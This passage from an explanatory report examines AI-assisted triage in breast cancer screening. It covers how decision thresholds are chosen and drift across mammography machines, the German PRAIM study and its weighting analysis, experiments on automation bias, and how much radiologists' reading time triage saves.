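Training also used the threshold. At the start of each pass through the training data, the software recalculated a provisional threshold from images it had set aside. Any cancer image that scored below this threshold plus a margin of 0.10 then added a penalty, so the network learned to score cancers above the range where the system closes exams as normal.

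The researchers chose the final threshold on a fifth of the exams, taking the highest score that kept the required share of cancers above it, and tested it on the other four-fifths. On a Canadian dataset, the system closed 19.7 percent of the exams while sending at least 98 percent of the cancers to radiologists. On a combined American and Australian dataset, it closed 14.3 percent. With the same training but without updating the threshold, it closed 15.5 percent of the Canadian exams and 9.9 percent of the combined set.

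The Canadian result has a certified limit of 0.70 percent cancer among the closed exams, which corresponds to finding one cancer in about 947 closed exams. This limit is above the cancer rate in ordinary screening, so a group of ordinary screening exams chosen at random would also meet it. In the Canadian dataset, 2.5 percent of exams showed cancer; at the usual screening rate, the same performance would give a limit of about 0.17 percent. To certify a rate below 0.1 percent directly at 99 percent confidence, a programme would need about 4,600 closed exams with no cancers.

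The Canadian test also had few cancers for choosing the threshold, about 30 in the fifth of the exams set aside for it. Missing one of 30 brings the share of cancers kept below 98 percent, so the threshold had to be set at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer. Shafie and colleagues report a closing rate only if the threshold also met its target on the other exams, and the standard method they used for comparison missed the 98 percent target there. With so few cancers, luck may have affected which methods passed.

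Their network was weak by current standards, with an AUROC of about 0.72. On the American and Australian data, it had the lowest AUROC of the five versions they trained but closed the most exams. A developer choosing a network for normal triage should therefore compare how many exams each can safely close, because AUROC also depends on how well a network ranks exams far from the threshold.

### Why thresholds drift

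Each threshold is a fixed number, but the AI's scores can shift from one site to another. Mammography machines differ in their detectors and image processing. The women screened may be older or younger, and radiologists may work differently.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, measured how the type of mammography machine affected AI performance in a Swiss screening programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores each exam from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine.

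| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all exams | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity at a shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity at a shared threshold of 23 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The Philips scores were about 10 points lower on average, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. A company executive told them that the system was trained mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images. With a shared threshold of 23, the AI would have missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machine. A separate threshold for Philips would have reduced this to 8. That is still poor, and the researchers suggest that the software may be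 unsuitable for some machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, and the Philips group had only 35 cancers including interval cancers, so the figures are uncertain.

Blum and colleagues tested a single threshold, but their scores show how decision referral would differ between Siemens and Philips exams. A lower threshold of 7 would close fewer than half of the Siemens exams but at least three-quarters of the Philips ones. An upper threshold of 50 would flag more than three-quarters of the Siemens cancers but fewer than a quarter of the Philips ones. When scores run low, sensitivity falls because normal triage closes more cancers and the safety net catches fewer. High scores mostly lead to extra reading and false alarms.

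A change in the population affects the choice of thresholds even if the images look the same. If cancer is half as common in one group of women as in another, an exam with a given low score is about half as likely to show cancer. Under the cost rule, both score thresholds should be higher for the group with less cancer.

When an AI system is less accurate at a new site, resetting the thresholds can partly make up for the loss without retraining the network. Dvijotham and colleagues tested the AI system from their British test at an American screening centre it had not been trained for, and its accuracy fell. They then adjusted CoDoC on local exams that included 139 cancers. On other exams from the same centre, the combination of AI and radiologist found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2), and radiologists read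 55 percent fewer exams.

Leibig and colleagues kept the validation thresholds unchanged in the external test of the German system. At all four lower thresholds, the share of normal exams the system closed was 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points higher in this test than at the internal sites, so the scores of normal exams had shifted down slightly. Decision referral still outperformed the radiologist.

A small shift affects decision referral less because several neighbouring settings also work. At the external sites, 8 of the 16 settings had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the radiologist. But the shift there was small, and the exams came from the same three manufacturers as the training data, so the test provides little evidence of how the settings would perform on a machine like the Philips one in Switzerland.

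For a new type of machine, a programme would have to check the thresholds on local exams before use and again during use. The lower threshold is harder to check because the check needs exams that show cancer. At 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, collecting 300 cancers from one type of machine takes about 50,000 exams.

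## What happened when German radiologists used the system

The 2022 simulation applied the AI's verdicts to exams that radiologists had read years earlier. PRAIM tested later versions of the software in the live screening programme, where radiologists could accept or ignore what it showed them. Eisemann and colleagues published the results in January 2025. Their co-authors included Leibig and Bunk, Vara's chief technology officer.

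### From the simulated design to the worklist

The software scored every exam, but only radiologists who used Vara's image viewer saw the result. Radiologists could choose for each exam whether to use that viewer or their usual one. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer, and to the control group if neither did. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59 percent of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers saw the software's results.

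| Exam's score | 2022 simulation | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | The AI's "normal" replaced the reader's verdict | The worklist showed a "normal" tag, and the radiologist still read the exam |
| Between the thresholds | The reader's original verdict counted | The radiologist read the exam with no tag and no alert |
| Above the upper threshold | The AI's "suspicious" replaced the reader's verdict | The radiologist read the exam first, and an alert appeared only if the verdict was "unsuspicious" |

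In PRAIM, unlike in the simulation, a missing "normal" tag told the radiologist that the software had doubts about an exam.

Vara also now used one model optimised for high sensitivity for normal triage and another optimised for high specificity for the safety net. Both took earlier mammograms into account when available. The company set the thresholds to tag about 60 percent of exams as normal and to flag 1.5 percent. It updated the product ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models, so the results are an average over several versions.

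### Detection and recall

Eisemann and colleagues report raw rates and rates that they weighted to make the two groups comparable:

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences per 1,000 women | 124.0 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 111.1 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
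| Cancers per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

The main result was a 17.6 percent higher weighted detection rate in the AI group (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8), or about 100 more cancers per 100,000 women. The weighted recall rate was 2.5 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance (−6.5 to +1.7). The researchers had set out to show that the software did not lower detection or raise recalls by more than 10 percent, and the results easily met both conditions.

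Detection rose by 12 to 23 percent in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round. The increase was statistically significant for women aged 60 to 69, women without dense breasts and women who had attended before. In the other subgroups, the increases of 12 to 19 percent could be due to chance.

Without the weights, the AI group's detection rate was only 8 percent higher and its recall rate was 16 percent higher, so the results depend heavily on whether the weighting is right.

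### Why the raw groups were not comparable

The worklist in Vara's viewer showed the "normal" tags before a radiologist opened any images. During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists read all the tagged exams in Vara's viewer, often from a tab that listed only those exams, and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

They had practical reasons for this. Both readers' markings are easier to display at a consensus conference if both used the same software, and exams without a tag are more likely to go to a conference. Vara's viewer also lacked some features at first, such as zooming into all four images at once. As a result, exams that the software had tagged as normal made up 59.4 percent of the AI group but only 53.3 percent of the control group.

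A simple example shows how much this habit can distort the comparison. Suppose two readers share 100,000 exams, and the software tags 60,000 of them as normal. The readers would find 12 cancers among the tagged exams and 600 among the others. They use the AI viewer for 90 percent of the tagged exams and 30 percent of the others, and the software has no effect on their judgement. The AI group then has 66,000 exams with about 191 cancers, or 2.9 per 1,000. The control group has 34,000 exams with about 421 cancers, or 12.4 per 1,000. Comparing the two groups directly would make it seem that the software caused readers to miss three-quarters of the cancers.

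Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with overlap weighting. They first estimated the probability, e, that an exam would end up in the AI group, given who its readers were and whether it had a "normal" tag. Each exam in the AI group then gets a weight of 1 − e, and each exam in the control group gets a weight of e. In the example, e is 0.9 for the tagged exams, so the 54,000 in the AI group count as 5,400, as do the 6,000 in the control group. For the other exams, e is 0.3, and both groups count as 8,400. The weighted detection rate is 9.2 per 1,000 in both groups, which correctly shows no effect.

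That rate is higher than the readers' true average of 6.1 per 1,000 because the weighted groups contain an artificial mix of exams. Weighted rates are useful for comparing the groups but do not describe the whole screening population. Exams from pairs of readers who almost always chose the same viewer get very little weight, since they provide little basis for comparison.

### What the weighting can fix

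The "normal" tags alone cannot explain why PRAIM's raw recall rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. Radiologists tended to open less suspicious exams in the AI viewer, which should have lowered the AI group's rate. Among exams without a tag, the raw rate was 92 recalls per 1,000 in the AI group and 70 in the control group. Correcting only for the tags would therefore make the difference in recalls larger.

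The correction must reflect differences between the readers. Pairs who recall many women, or who work at sites where recalls are common, evidently used the software more. Weighting makes each pair count equally in both groups, which is a sensible way to remove that difference, but the finding that the software did not increase recalls depends entirely on the weighting.

The researchers chose the method by simulating the radiologists' habit and testing several analyses on the simulated data. Only overlap weighting gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. The increase stayed at 17.6 percent when they added age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist to the main analysis, and it was 19.0 percent when they adjusted for individual readers instead of pairs. A placebo analysis, which replaced the software with an intervention that does nothing,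 gave an average difference of 0.8 percent. It kept the assumptions of the main model, so it could show that the weights remove the known bias but could not detect an unknown one.

Weighting can balance only the factors the researchers recorded and put into the model. For example, a radiologist might open an exam in Vara's viewer, notice something suspicious and submit the report from the other viewer. Any cancer found would then count for the control group, and the study would underestimate the software's benefit.

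The choice of exams may also have favored the AI group. The model distinguishes exams with a "normal" tag from all others, but it does not separate the most suspicious exams from the uncertain ones. Among exams without a tag, 3.7 percent in the AI group had scores above the upper threshold, compared with 3.3 percent in the control group. Radiologists could not influence these scores, so the AI group had slightly more exams that were likely to show cancer. These are raw percentages, and weighting by reader pair may remove the difference. If it does not, the choice of exams explains a small part of the higher detection rate.

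Randomly assigning exams to the two viewers would have avoided the problem. But Eisemann and colleagues published the anonymised data and their code, so other researchers can test different corrections.

### Which cancers the AI group found

Of the roughly 100 additional cancers per 100,000 women, about 60 were in situ and 40 invasive. The weighted rate of in situ cancers was 1.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group, an increase of 68 percent. The rate of invasive cancers was 5.2 compared with 4.8, an increase of 8 percent that could be due to chance.

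The invasive cancers also differed by grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look and how fast the tumour is likely to grow:

| Weighted rate per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 (slowest) | 1.2 | 0.9 | +30.0% (0.7 to 67.9) |
| Grade 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | +9.8% (−23.2... |

| Grade 2 (correct figures, replacing the row above) | 3.1 | 2.8 | +9.8% (−6.0 to 28.2) |
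| Grade 3 (fastest) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −28.7% (−48.4 to −1.4) |

It seems unlikely that the software made radiologists worse at finding grade 3 cancers. The result is barely significant and is one of many comparisons. Grades were also missing for 8.7 percent of invasive cancers in the AI group, compared with 4.6 percent in the other group, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, there is no sign that the additional detections included more of the fastest-growing cancers.

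This raises the question of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. A woman with such a cancer has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, without benefit. Eisemann and colleagues point out that some of the additional in situ cancers might have become invasive if they had not been detected, and been found before or at the next screening.

The two explanations predict different results in later years. If the software found dangerous cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer interval cancers and fewer invasive cancers at their next screening. If it mostly found harmless ones, those numbers should hardly change. The researchers expected an answer after two to three years of follow-up, and the last women in the study had their mammograms in February 2023. The University of Lübeck lists the project as completed, but Eisemann and colleagues do not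 appear to have published the follow-up results by early December 2026. MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, has reported interval cancer results, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* summarises.

### What radiologists did with the alerts

| Safety net in the AI group | Exams |
|---|---|
| Score above the upper threshold | 3,959 |
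| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

In the 1,726 exams that scored high but produced no alert, the radiologist had already called the exam suspicious. Radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts they saw, and the conference then cleared about half of those exams. Of the 541 women recalled after the radiologist accepted an alert, 38 percent had cancer, compared with 15 percent of all recalled women in the study.

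Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive, 61 were in situ and one was another type. About 30 percent were in situ, compared with 19 percent of all cancers in the study.

Some of these 204 cancers would probably have reached the conference through the other reader even without the safety net. An accepted alert shows that one reader changed a verdict, and in the 2022 simulation about a quarter of the detected cancers had come from only one of the two readers. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net, but that is true only if the other reader had also cleared the exams. Even if the programme would have missed them all, they amount to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women. That is a little less than the weighted increase of 1.0, although 0.8 is well within that increase's confidence interval (0.3 to 1.7).

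Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. The researchers do not know how many of those women had cancer, and they planned to use follow-up data to find out. In the simulation, every flag counted as a vote for the conference. Doing the same in PRAIM would have let a second physician look at the rejected alerts with little extra work, since it would have added at most 1,156 exams to the 32,341 that the AI group sent to conferences, an increase of 3.6 percent.

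### Faster reading of tagged exams

Radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for exams with a "normal" tag, 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor a flag, and 99 seconds for safety-net exams. The means were much higher, at 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for all others, so some exams must have stayed open for a long time.

These times do not show that the tags made reading faster, because the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group and exams the software classifies as normal are probably quicker to read anyway. If the tags did speed up reading, radiologists may have saved time on exams that needed little attention, or they may have looked less carefully because they felt reassured by the tag.

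### Did the tags make radiologists miss cancers?

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Eisemann and colleagues argue that the safety net limits this bias because radiologists commit to a verdict before they see an alert. The "normal" tag, however, appears before the radiologist looks at the images, and the researchers acknowledge that it may work partly through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

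In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. He calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The safety net follows that advice because it appears only after the radiologist's own reading, whereas the tag appears before it.

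PRAIM allows a rough test, because the software also tagged exams in the control group, where neither reader submitted the report from the viewer that showed the tags. The following rates are unadjusted, and the cancer counts are small:

| Exams with a "normal" tag | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Consensus conferences per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
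| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged exams, 16 more than they did. With only 45 cancers in total, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The difference could also come from how radiologists chose their viewer, particularly if some switched after noticing something suspicious.

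Recalls were no less common in the AI group, but this is weak evidence against automation bias because its radiologists recalled more women in general. The AI group sent 23.0 percent of untagged exams to a conference, compared with 17.6 percent in the control group. Among exams the software had tagged as normal, the two groups sent almost the same share. This is what one would expect if the tags influenced the radiologists, although differences between readers could produce the same pattern.

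If the tags caused misses, they caused few. In the control group, tagged exams contained only about 2 percent of the detected cancers. The difference between the groups is roughly 6 missed cancers per 100,000 women, compared with up to 78 that radiologists found after safety-net alerts.

### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies show larger effects. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 exams without AI. Six weeks later, they read the exams again with Lunit's software, which marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent.

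The readers did not always follow the software. On 14 normal exams that it had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21 percent when they read alone to 39 percent when they used the software. A missing mark seems to have reassured them more than a mark alarmed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers therefore suggest vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers.

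The 45 percent relative drop in sensitivity matches the raw difference in PRAIM's tagged exams, probably by coincidence. The researchers selected the exams so that the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and such cases are much rarer in practice. The readers also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and they all read without AI first, so the order may have affected the results.

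*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

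By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8 percent) than without it (85.0 percent).

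In an eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers at Radboud University, radiologists looked at lesions for 5.4 seconds with AI support and 4.4 seconds without it, Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports. Their gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast with AI and 11.1 percent without. Accuracy was at least as good with the software. Looking at less of the image is efficient when the software has marked the right place, but it could lead radiologists to miss lesions the software did not mark.

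None of these experiments tested a "normal" tag on a whole exam in a worklist where nearly all tags are right. But they show that a radiologist's check on a tagged exam can be weaker than an independent reading, so a programme should not assume that the radiologist will catch the software's mistakes.

### If nobody had read the tagged exams

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every exam with a "normal" tag in the AI group had received a normal result without a radiologist. They removed all conferences, recalls and cancers that came from those exams and compared the rest with the control group, using the same weights:

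| Per 1,000 women | Tagged exams unread | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences | 89.5 | 111.1 | −19.4% (−21.5 to −17.4) |
| Recalls | 32.6 | 38.3 | −15.0% (−18.6 to −11.2) |
| Biopsies | 10.1 | 9.6 | +5.8% (−2.7 to 15.0) |
| Cancers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +16.7% (4.9 to 29.9) |

The calculation removes 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers from the AI group, so radiologists had recalled about 95 women with tagged exams for each cancer they found.

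The increase in cancer detection over the control group falls from 17.6 to 16.7 percent when nobody reads the tagged exams. The remaining increase comes from the other exams, where radiologists had the safety net. Vara's summary of the study, *PRAIM*, says that detection rates "still improved" without a radiologist reviewing the tagged exams. This is true compared with ordinary double reading, but a programme already using the software with two readers would find slightly fewer cancers if it stopped reading those exams.

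If the tags made radiologists less careful, unaided readers would have found more than the 20 lost cancers in the same exams. The comparison with the control group is still fair, because that group includes the 25 cancers its readers found among tagged exams. The scenario also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did in the study, although almost all the easy ones would be gone.

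PRAIM measured how radiologists performed when they had the software available. Because radiologists read every exam, the study cannot show how a programme performs when they do not. It also did not compare the AI with a human reader, since each exam in both groups had two radiologists. Yet Vara's website displays a quotation according to which PRAIM demonstrates that AI can safely serve as an independent reader. Alexander Katalinic, the study's senior author, told Science News in *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* that AI is at least as good as a human reader and that the study shows it is even better.

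In September 2026, Vara, which makes the system tested in PRAIM, received European clearance to report clearly normal exams without a radiologist. The company said in a press release that PRAIM provided an important part of the evidence. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the study had tested a different mode of use.

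## How much reading stays with radiologists

Based on its scores alone, the software in PRAIM left 41.8 percent of exams to radiologists. Other versions of decision referral leave radiologists between about a third and nearly two-thirds of exams.

A Danish simulation from 2022, which Sossavi and colleagues include in their review, applied decision referral to 114,421 past exams. The software classified exams scoring below 5 out of 10 as normal, recalled every woman whose exam scored above 9.989, and left the rest to two radiologists. This approach found 779 cancers and recalled 2,357 women, compared with 791 cancers and 2,898 recalls for double reading.

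| | Exams the software decides | Exams left to radiologists | Readings left per 100 exams (double reading: 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German simulation, main setting | 65% | 35% | 135 |
| PRAIM, by score | 58.2% | 41.8% | 84 (200 in practice) |
| Dutch simulation | 38.1% | 61.9% | 124 |
| Danish simulation | 62.6% | 37.4% | 75 |

The designs rank differently in the last column. In the German simulation, the software replaces one reader on the exams it decides, and the other reader still reads all 100. The Dutch design refers far more exams to radiologists, but neither reader reads the exams the software decides, so it leaves slightly less reading than the German simulation. PRAIM saved no readings because two radiologists read every exam, whatever its score.

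### What moves the share

The lower threshold has the most effect on how much radiologists read. With the upper threshold fixed at SN@0.98, the German network would refer about 24 percent of the external exams at its loosest lower threshold and about 54 percent at its strictest. That range is wider than the gap between any two designs in the table. The upper threshold has little direct effect on reading, since it removes only about 2 percent of exams in the German simulation, and in the Dutch one the software recalls only about 0.45 percent of women by itself.

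The literature review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists workload reductions of 38 to 63 percent and declines to average them, arguing that the saving "is a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology." This is a useful warning against comparing products by workload, but it is slightly overstated, because a better network can close more exams for the same loss of cancers. At a threshold meant to keep 98 percent of cancers, the German network closed 53.1 percent of normal exams at the external sites, while the much weaker network that Shafie and colleagues tested closed 19.7 percent of its Canadian exams. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation on three-dimensional mammograms in which AI triage cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of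 the screen-detected cancers.

The confidence measure may also reduce the share of exams left to radiologists. The Dutch researchers had to leave them 91.1 percent of exams without one, compared with 61.9 percent with one, although part of that difference may come from letting the software recall women.

How many cancers the software can acceptably miss depends on whether it is compared with one reader or two. A single German reader misses enough cancers that normal triage can miss 3 in 100 and the software and radiologist together still do better. Against double reading, every cancer that triage misses counts against them. A German programme that wanted triage to miss no more than about 1 in 100 would need NT@0.99, which refers about 54 percent of exams to radiologists. That is close to the Dutch figure, and the Dutch researchers also had to match two readers.

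The Danish design was also compared with two readers and referred only 37.4 percent to radiologists, but it lost 12 of 791 cancers, or 1.5 percent. The Dutch researchers chose cut-offs that lost none in the half of the data used for tuning. The networks and the women screened also differed, so these results can't separate the causes of the gap between 37 and 62 percent.

### The average across studies

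Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies published up to January 2024, with about 1.03 million exams. They report that designs sorting exams by AI score had 44 to 70 percent fewer first readings, 11 percent fewer recalls (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 18) and practically unchanged cancer detection.

The range of 44 to 70 percent for readings saved is less reliable than it looks. The 44 percent comes from MASAI, where a human still read every exam. The 70 percent comes from a Turkish simulation whose researchers set the threshold on the same exams they used to test it. The range leaves out an American simulation of normal triage that closed only 19 percent of exams, although the review lists that study. It also mixes two measures, because MASAI's figure is a share of all readings and the German simulation's 63 percent is a share of one reader's exams. As a share of all readings, the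 German saving is about 32 percent.

The five studies behind the recall figure disagree a good deal:

| | Change in recalls |
|---|---|
| Swedish simulation, normal triage before two readers | −22% |
| Danish simulation | −19% |
| American simulation, normal triage before one reader | −10% |
| German simulation (one reader's suspicious verdicts, not recalls) | −8% |
| MASAI | +5% |

In all four simulations the software closed exams, removing the false alarms readers would have raised on them. MASAI's software closed none, and recalls rose slightly. An 11 percent reduction is therefore a plausible guess for a design that closes exams, though each programme's result will depend on how often its readers currently raise false alarms on easy exams. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies of various designs and found 5 percent fewer recalls,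 a difference that could be due to chance.

Designs in which AI replaces one reader halve the first readings, but they can send many more exams to arbitration. In two of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues list, arbitration rose by 270 and 305 percent. In the two triage simulations that counted arbitration and closed exams, arbitration fell by 28 and 29 percent.

### From exams to hours

Closing the 57 percent of exams that the software tagged would save about 43 percent of the reading time, because those exams are quicker to read. Eisemann and colleagues measured mean reading times of 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for the others. In every 100 exams, the 56.7 tagged exams therefore took about 2,210 seconds and the other 43.3 took about 2,900.

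Sossavi and colleagues write that the median reading time in PRAIM fell by 43 percent, from 67 to 39 seconds. But these figures are means, and they compare two kinds of exam that radiologists read during the same period. The Dutch researchers did not measure reading time. Verboom told RSNA that further research, ideally a prospective trial, is needed to find out how much time radiologists would save by reading 38 percent fewer exams.

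Radiologists also spend time on consensus conferences and on examining the women they recall. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected times for both tasks in the Norwegian screening programme. A consensus discussion averaged 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the clinics' schedules allowed about an hour of one radiologist's time for each recalled woman. The table below gives hours of radiologists' time per 100,000 women. It combines the Norwegian times with PRAIM's reading times and PRAIM's calculation of what would happen if nobody read the tagged exams, and it assumes three physicians at each German conference.

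| | Two radiologists read every exam | Nobody reads the tagged exams | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2,840 | 1,610 | −43% |
| Consensus conferences | 1,220 | 980 | −19% |
| Examining recalled women | 3,830 | 3,260 | −15% |
| Total | 7,890 | 5,850 | −26% |

The rates for conferences and recalls in the first column come from PRAIM's control group. The hours are approximate, because German conferences and follow-up appointments may take more or less time than Norwegian ones. Hovda and colleagues allowed five minutes and 2.5 radiologists per consensus discussion to avoid underestimating the work. Using those figures would nearly double the second row. The reading times may be too high, because some exams stay open while the radiologist does something else. In Norway, excluding the 0.6 percent of readings longer than ten minutes lowered the mean from 48 to 41 seconds.

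Even so, the table shows that reading is only about a third of the work, and that about two-fifths of the time saved would come from having fewer conferences and recalls. Conversely, an increase of 1,230 recalls per 100,000 women, from 3.8 to about 5.1 percent, would cancel the 1,230 hours saved on reading.

Hovda and colleagues found the same narrow margin when they calculated the effect of replacing one of two readers with AI in Norway. It would save 3.3 years of full-time work, but a rise in recalls from 3.2 to 5.5 percent would add 4.6 years. They report that reading screening mammograms takes up about 9 percent of the working time of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, who also examine women with symptoms. Halving that reading would free 4.5 percent of their time, and cutting it by 43 percent would free about 4 percent. A country whose radiologists do little besides screening would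 gain more.

Extra reviews by the safety net can also reduce the saving. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI system on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. In the main design, the AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that an exam was normal, and it sent any exam that it alone found suspicious to an additional review, which happened for 12.4 percent of all exams. The design cut the number of readings by 31 percent if one person did each review, by 25 percent with two and by 19 percent with three.

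Each extra reviewer adds about 6 percentage points to the reading workload, because 12.4 reviews per 100 exams are 6 percent of the 200 readings those exams normally need. The German safety net flags 1.5 to 2 percent of exams, so each extra person at the conference adds at most 1 point. Counting readings overstates the work in the Scottish reviews, since 63 percent of them took 30 seconds or less.

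Simulations can overestimate how much AI reduces workload. The 2022 simulation, which used exams from the Danish Capital Region, predicted a 62.6 percent reduction in reading workload. The region now uses AI routinely, and de Vries and colleagues report that its reading workload has fallen by 33.5 percent, a little over half as much.

### One reader or both

If only one of the two readers uses decision referral, at least one radiologist still reads every exam. At the main German setting, this removes 65 of the 200 readings needed to double-read 100 exams. If both readers use it, it removes 130, and most exams get no human reading. Leibig and colleagues point out that using it for both readers saves more than replacing one reader with standalone AI, which removes 100.

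In PRAIM, one reader used the software for 152,970 exams and both readers used it for 107,769. That is about 40 percent of all readings in the study, a much smaller share than the size of the AI group suggests. If the radiologists using the software had skipped the tagged exams, the 12 sites would have done roughly a quarter fewer readings.

When both readers use the same software, the second vote can't correct a wrong answer on the exams that the software closes.

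At the main setting, 18 cancers per 100,000 women score below the lower threshold, and the programme would lose all of them if no radiologist read the exams. If one radiologist still reads those exams unaided, it loses 5 to 9. The published settings imply that this reader finds at most 13 of the 18. The reader finds at least 9 on average, because each cancer in the data was found by at least one of the two original readers.

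The safety net has the opposite effect, since a flag that reaches both readers can catch a cancer that both would have missed. The screening programme that Fisches simulated on British exams had itself detected 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women. In the simulation, decision referral for one reader detected 8.24 and cut the workload by 37 percent, while decision referral for the whole programme detected 8.59 and cut the workload by 81 percent. Shared errors therefore did not cancel out the gain there, provided the simulation was right to credit the software with cancers that no reader had reported.

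A compromise is to have one radiologist read the exams the software tags as clear and two read the rest. With PRAIM's times, this saves about 22 percent of the reading time instead of 43. It protects patients less than it seems to, because the tagged exams contain so few cancers. PRAIM's radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged exams, or one in about 5,800. A German radiologist who read only tagged exams, at the required minimum of 5,000 women a year, would find fewer than one cancer a year. It is hard to stay alert when cancers are that rare, and it would be hard for anyone to notice if the radiologist had stopped looking carefully.

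Hovda and colleagues mention that two AI models could replace both radiologists on exams that the models classify as negative. This would restore a second opinion while adding almost no time, but it only helps if the models make different mistakes. Two networks trained on similar images could easily miss the same cancers.

### A worklist without the easy exams

All these savings rest on the assumption that radiologists read the remaining exams as well as they did before. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out any effect of a change in workload on performance. None of the four studies in the first table tested the assumption.

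One thing that could change their performance is how common cancer is on the list. The effect of decision referral on this rate depends on what happens to the exams with high scores:

| Exams | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| PRAIM, all exams | 6.2 |
| PRAIM, exams without a "normal" tag | 14.2 |
| German simulation, referred band | about 6 |
| Dutch simulation, all exams | about 9 |
| Dutch simulation, referred exams | 8.6 |

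In PRAIM, radiologists read the high-scoring exams as well as the uncertain ones, so cancer was more than twice as common on a list without the exams the software had tagged as normal. When the software also decides the high-scoring exams, it removes most of the cancers along with most of the normal exams, so the cancer rate among the remaining exams hardly changes. Those exams are still harder on average, because the obvious cancers and the obvious normals are gone.

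Experiments show that readers respond to how common cancer is. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 exams with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of a Boston hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1 percent of exams. The 14 radiologists there missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 exams in one laboratory session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital were found by all six. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

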